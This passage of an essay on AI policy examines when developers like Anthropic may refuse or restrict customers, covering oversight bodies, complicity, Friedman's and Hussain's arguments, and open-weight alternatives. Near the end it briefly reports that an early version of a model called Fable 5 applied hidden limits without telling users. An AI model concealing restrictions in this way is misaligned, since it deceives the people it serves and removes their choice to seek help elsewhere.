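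The panel would have to work faster than Meta's board usually does. Under its bylaws, the board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. An organisation that was refused early access to Mythos could have waited six months for an answer, and Anthropic expected that other companies might have similar models by then. The board's expedited procedure, which takes at most 30 days, would suit such cases better.

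Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. The $280 million works out to about $1.4 million for each of some 200 decisions, although it also paid for policy advice and future operations. Several developers could share one panel, which would spread the cost and prevent any single company from closing it by withdrawing.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to go further and create outside review bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members from around the world and published decisions. As members of Meta's Oversight Board, they have an interest in seeing it copied, but they admit it is "far from perfect". Such a panel could tell Anthropic whether it had applied its Mythos criteria fairly to ENISA. It would have less authority to decide whether the Pentagon should accept a limit on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon would see it as another unelected group.

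### What developers have adopted so far

Anthropic has the most elaborate structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has appointed a majority of the directors. Yoshino and Lemos call this innovative but object that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override them. Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, the trust can influence who runs the company, but rejected customers cannot appeal to it.

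Anthropic has also published a constitution for Claude, which states the principles it wants the model to follow and gives critics a written standard to cite. Suzanne Nossel, another board member, objected in the Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the constitution recognises no rights for users and has no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, but Just Security noted in March 2026 that the committee's decisions are not public.

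Developers have adopted published principles and some internal supervision, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide for themselves whether they wrongly refused someone vetted access. The Oversight Board has started to comment on AI uninvited. In July 2026 it warned that leading models might be restricting free expression (Bell, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, 2026), and in October it published an open letter to developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board has no power to make developers change a decision, though it can embarrass them.

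A law could supply the authority that both voluntary arrangements lack. In August 2026 a Lawfare podcast discussed reports that the White House might set up an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it and hears appeals. A similar body for AI could bind American developers that would never join a voluntary group, and fees from all its members would make it less dependent on any one of them. It could do little about a Chinese open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It would also give the government more influence over who may buy, and after the Mythos export order some developers and customers would want firm limits on that influence.

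## The main arguments for and against leaving the decision to the seller

No AI regulator of that kind exists yet, so developers make most of these decisions themselves. Several arguments in ethics and political philosophy bear on whether they should, and each is convincing for some restrictions but weak for others.

### The freedom to decline

People may normally refuse to make or sell something, and they keep that freedom when they form a company. A buyer has no claim to a product that the seller never promised, so the seller may turn the buyer away or offer the product only on certain terms. Sellers also have this freedom under US law (*Colgate*), but the moral argument doesn't depend on that law.

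The economist Milton Friedman described the principle behind leaving the decision to the seller in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). In an ideal free market, he wrote, "no individual can coerce any other", and people who would not benefit from an exchange can stay out of it.

Critics answer that a refusal can hurt as much as coercion when the buyer has nowhere else to go. Defenders of the seller can reply that a refusal leaves the buyer no worse off than if the seller had never existed, whereas coercion makes people worse off. That reply works for a new customer but not for one that has already planned around the product. The freedom to decline is therefore a much better defense of Amodei, who offered to help the Pentagon switch, than of Musk, who reportedly ordered coverage cut around Kherson.

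The argument would also protect a developer that refused customers for a silly reason, so it can show that a refusal is permissible but not that anyone else has reason to accept the standard behind it. Buyers are equally free to refuse a deal, so the Pentagon could stop buying Claude without proving that Anthropic's limits were wrong.

### The wish not to be complicit

Some legal uses of a product are wrong. Someone who knowingly supplies the means for a wrong shares some responsibility for it. Nobody should have to do that, so a seller may refuse to sell for those uses.

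Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of fourteen scholars, defended Anthropic's two limits in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. They argued that private communication serves human relationships, and that a government that collects it in bulk treats people as objects. They also argued that mass surveillance conflicts with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should handle a matter, because it gives a distant central authority the power to judge individuals. They accepted that privacy is not an absolute right.

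The scholars drew their argument about weapons from the just war tradition. Before each use of force, a person must judge whether it is proportionate to the military aim and spares people who are not fighting. They thought this judgment required practical wisdom and could not be reduced to matching patterns. They concluded that a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight could never meet the tradition's conditions.

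The arguments so far cover only why the uses are wrong. In The Catholic University of America's interview *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, Charles Camosy, one of the fourteen, explained why a supplier would share the blame. He said that producers have a "significant and ongoing moral relationship" to what they make and how people use it. He did not think a corporation was a person in the full moral sense, so he placed the responsibility on the people who lead it and work for it.

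Camosy gave the example of a Catholic hospital with a federal contract. He said the hospital should refuse if the government demanded that it prescribe contraceptive pills for birth control. Many people think the Church is mistaken about contraception, so the example shows that an argument from conscience also protects people whose moral views others reject. The PNC employees who objected to a media company's conservative owners could have made the same argument.

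It is also hard to say where complicity stops. A company that sells electricity to a data centre contributes to everything Claude does there, but letting that company inspect each use would be absurd. A defender can reply that responsibility depends on how much the supplier knows and how directly its product contributes. The electricity company sells the same power to everyone and can't tell what a customer does with it. Anthropic knew which uses it had excluded and why the department wanted the exclusions removed, and it would have had to keep training new versions of Claude for the department. Besides, a person who refuses on grounds of conscience asks only not to take part, which others can accept even if they think the person is wrong, as long as someone else will sell.

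Pfizer's case fits this argument well because its drugs would directly cause prisoners' deaths, the company knew what prisons wanted them for, and it claimed no right to stop executions by other means. Anthropic's case fits less well. The scholars' test requires a sound judgement about civilians, which people can also get badly wrong, yet Amodei's red lines did not cover strikes that people order with Claude's help.

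### What the maker knows

The maker of a complicated product usually knows more than its customers about how the product fails. Those failures can hurt customers who misjudge the risk, or bystanders who have no say. So the maker may rule out uses for which the product isn't good enough.

The theologians' brief helps show the limit of this argument. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists agreed with Amodei that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. They contrasted this with Waymo, which they said expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But they would oppose autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". A perfectly reliable model would therefore remove Amodei's main objection but not theirs. Because their objection doesn't depend on special knowledge of Claude, Anthropic's knowledge would not strengthen it.

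One way to test whether a seller's objection comes from knowing the product's faults is to ask whether it would still object if the product did exactly what the customer wanted, without errors. If it would, the objection has some other basis. With a flawless Claude, Anthropic could drop its demand that a human review Claude's diagnoses, but it would still object to mass surveillance and to customers who build competing models.

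Mythos needs a different test because a more reliable hacking model is more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic knew how much the model could do for an attacker, and nobody was better placed to measure that. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, acted on similar knowledge in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. This knowledge is a good reason to delay a release, but it doesn't show who should get access first.

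A seller can present a commercial preference as a technical warning, and the buyer may be unable to tell the difference. The seller can address this worry by publishing its tests or letting outsiders repeat them, but then the buyer can rely on the evidence, and the seller's word matters less.

### Friedman's unelected officials

Friedman used the market principle mainly to criticise companies with social aims. He argued that an executive works for the owners, who generally want as much profit as they can make within the law and ethical custom. An executive who gives up profit for a social aim is spending the owners' money on something they did not choose, or the customers' or employees' money if prices rise or wages fall. In Friedman's view, this amounts to taxing people and deciding how to spend the money, which is the government's job. It makes the executive an unelected civil servant,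 which he called "intolerable". Palmer Luckey applied much the same idea to defence contracts when he objected to Anthropic's military limits.

Friedman also anticipated Amodei's argument that Congress moves too slowly. He thought people who say a problem is too urgent for politics "have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens" and are looking for an undemocratic way around them. He also doubted that executives would choose well, since running a company well does not make someone an expert on inflation. The same doubt applies to Musk's forecast of how Russia would respond to an attack on its fleet.

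This is a strong argument against some companies, but Friedman allowed more refusals than his reputation suggests. He did not object when a company served its own long-term interest and called that social responsibility, although he thought it hypocritical. Pfizer could therefore keep its drugs out of executions to protect its reputation. He also accepted that owners may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school.

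Public benefit corporations rely on a similar idea. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Investors in Anthropic can find out beforehand that it may give up revenue for its mission, so Amodei is not taxing them without their consent when he turns down a contract.

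This answers Friedman's complaint on behalf of shareholders but not his complaint on behalf of the public. Investors can agree to a purpose for their own company, but their agreement doesn't give the company authority over anyone else. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, so a hospital that Anthropic left off its list for Mythos can't sue on that ground.

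Citigroup's rules for gun retailers are a good example of what Friedman feared, because the retailers and their customers bore much of the cost. His argument is weaker against Anthropic's surveillance limit, because Anthropic risked its own revenue and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Amodei also wasn't trying to get around a vote he had lost, since Congress had not decided whether the government may use AI to build profiles from purchased data.

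Friedman did not object to an individual owner giving up profit for a social aim. Such an owner spends their own money, and any side effects on others would tend to be minor because a small business is unlikely to have monopoly power. Once the owners of a public benefit corporation have agreed to give up profit for a social aim, the remaining objection depends mostly on how much power the company has over everyone else.

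### Hussain's democratic conditions

The philosopher Waheed Hussain examined that kind of power in shoppers in his 2012 paper *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* He argued that society creates and maintains the market, including each person's power to buy or refuse to buy. A shopper who uses this power to change others' behaviour, for example by buying fair-trade coffee so that manufacturers will treat growers better, is helping to decide how society develops. In a democracy, people should make such decisions through a process that includes others and gives public reasons, so the shopper must meet standards like those for making laws.

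Hussain did not apply his six conditions to people who choose only by price and quality. He thought the market needs such choices to produce its main benefit, a vast number of exchanges that leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Fink and Schubert quote the conditions in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism* and point out that he also did not apply them to shoppers who only want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing themselves.

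Two restrictions by companies would do roughly as follows if the conditions applied to sellers:

| Hussain's condition | Anthropic's surveillance limit | Citigroup's gun policy |
|---|---|---|
| It deprives nobody of basic liberties | Met | Disputed, because it restricted some lawful gun purchases |
| It advances a reasonable view of the common good | Met | Met |
| The democratic process has not already addressed the issue | Probably met | Not met, since federal law already had rules on background checks and age |
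| A representative and deliberative process guides it | Not met | Not met |
| It produces standards that could become law | Met | Met |
| It raises awareness and, if necessary, seeks legislation | Met once Amodei argued for it publicly | Unclear |

Fink and Schubert reject Hussain's position for three reasons. First, a boycotter who violates a supplier's rights could escape his conditions by becoming selfish and shopping for bargains, which is hardly a moral improvement. Second, his premises are about practices that change society, but he applies the conditions according to the shopper's motive, even though one person's coffee purchase doesn't change society. Third, his premises conflict. Bargain hunting can transform whole towns, and ethical shopping can make people better off by reducing pollution, so the same purchase may both need and not need to meet democratic standards. Fink and Schubert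 conclude that the state has the main duty to protect people from harmful economic change, and that consumers take on this duty only if the state fails.

Other philosophers have defended ethical shoppers more directly. *Ethical Consumerism* (MacDonald and Barry, 2018) groups fair-trade purchases and threatened boycotts with activism, volunteering and donations as ways to change the world. The comparison is helpful because nobody expects volunteers to have a democratic mandate. But volunteers also have little power to make others comply.

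Part of Hussain's argument also applies to sellers, and one part is stronger when applied to them. A frontier developer can change what a government or an industry is able to do, while a single coffee drinker has almost no influence. Fink and Schubert's point about purchases that change nothing is therefore much weaker for frontier developers.

Their point about motives becomes more serious for sellers. Anthropic bans customers from building competing models mainly to protect its business. Hussain's exemption for ordinary market choices might excuse that ban, while the surveillance limit would have to pass all six conditions. That would apply the stricter test to the wrong restriction, because the surveillance limit protects people outside the contract, while a ban on competitors, as Henderson and Lemley argued, mostly protects the developer. For sellers, the conditions should depend on how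 a restriction affects other people, whatever its motive.

The demand for a representative process is the hardest for any company to meet, and Hussain later doubted that companies should try. *Accountable to Whom?* (Hussain and Moriarty, 2018) argues that companies which help to set public standards should be removed from policymaking altogether. Competition constantly pressures companies to make profits, so they tend to argue for policies that raise profits over those that serve the common good. Reducing a company's power would not remove that pressure. Hussain and Moriarty would leave policymaking to political campaign groups and other organisations that properly represent people.

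On that view, Anthropic could not have made its choice of partners for Mythos democratic by consulting more people. That seems right, but somebody had to choose in April 2026, and no representative body was ready to do it. Hussain's argument is therefore a good reason to hand such decisions to a suitable body when one exists. It is not a reason to object when a seller only refuses to let its own product be used for a particular purpose, because Hussain never applied his conditions to sellers avoiding their own involvement in something they think is wrong.

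### Why the number of suppliers is not enough

A seller's power depends on what other sellers do. Suppose four developers each have a 30 percent chance of refusing some lawful use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is about 0.8 percent (0.3⁴). If they always decide alike, it is 30 percent, the same as if there were only one seller. If they all follow a common lead half the time and decide independently the other half, it is about 15 percent.

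Four is a realistic number. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, counts four substantive providers of closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private.

Each developer refuses 30 percent of the time in all of these examples, so nobody could find the difference without comparing the companies' decisions. Developers can also make similar decisions without any agreement, because their lawyers give similar advice, they fear the same scandal, or the same officials pressure them.

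Refused customers differ in how easily they can find another supplier. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the department without a supplier for long. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have similar bans on using their models' answers to train a general-purpose chatbot. The largest American banks' refusals also overlapped, so the case for a duty to serve depends on more than the number of suppliers.

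Identical refusals are sometimes acceptable. Every developer should refuse to write ransomware, and a ban that only one adopted would protect few people. But a rule that all suppliers share affects buyers much as a law would, so it needs the same kind of public justification. Criminal law provides that justification for the ban on ransomware.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

A buyer whom all four developers refuse can still download an open-weight model, and the best of these are now close behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

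Other estimates are similar. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, and its estimate for the first months of 2026 was four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. These groups used different tests, so the small differences are weak evidence of whether the gap is growing.

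The lag is longer for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

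A model that is three months behind will sort invoices perfectly well for the logistics firm in Singapore. A six-month lag may be much too long for a hospital defending itself against attackers who have a newer model. An American intelligence agency would probably not want to rely on a Chinese model, so Ergo's lag matters more to it than Kimi's. The buyer also needs powerful computers and staff who can run the model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap may be larger than these figures suggest.

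When buyers have good alternatives, a refusal to sell is easier to justify to them, but the claim that refusing prevents harm is weaker. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation. Anthropic's filters can therefore delay criminals, but probably only by months. This doesn't affect the argument from complicity, because a person can refuse to take part in something without believing that refusing will stop it.

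Governments could remove this alternative by banning open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If a ban passed and worked, buyers' access would depend much more on whether the few closed developers made the same decisions.

### From declining to governing

A seller is declining to take part when it keeps its own product out of a use, but it is governing its customers when it uses their need for the product to control what they do more generally. One test is whether the seller would object if the customer did the same thing with another company's product. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which suggests he was only declining to take part. Citigroup was governing, because its policy applied to guns that its money had not paid for.

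Setting conditions on what buyers do with a product after the sale is closer to declining to sell than it looks. Lundbeck made buyers promise not to pass its drug on for executions. This bound people well beyond the first sale, but only in what they did with Lundbeck's drug. If Lundbeck had refused to supply hospitals in any state that kept the death penalty, it would have been governing.

A restriction can also become a way of governing if the customer has no substitute, because the seller then determines what the customer can do at all. The seller has the same power for a while if it announces a limit after the customer has come to depend on the product, as Ukraine depended on Starlink. Deciding case by case gives the seller more power, because the customer has to please the seller to get permission each time instead of planning around a fixed rule.

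Secrecy similarly limits customers' choices. If Claude openly declines to help, a customer can try another model. The hidden limits in the first version of Fable 5 took that choice away. Even Friedman, who wanted companies to pursue profit, said they must compete "without deception or fraud".

A restriction's effect may not match the seller's aim. Anthropic meant its ownership rule partly to influence what others could build, since it wanted to slow Chinese AI development as well as keep Claude away from risky customers. But the rule does little to limit the firm in Singapore, which can use Kimi. With Mythos, Anthropic may have wanted only to avoid arming criminals, but nobody else sold an equivalent in April 2026, so by choosing 50 partners it also decided which organisations could protect themselves first. Defenders now have other options, so a refusal has much less effect on them.
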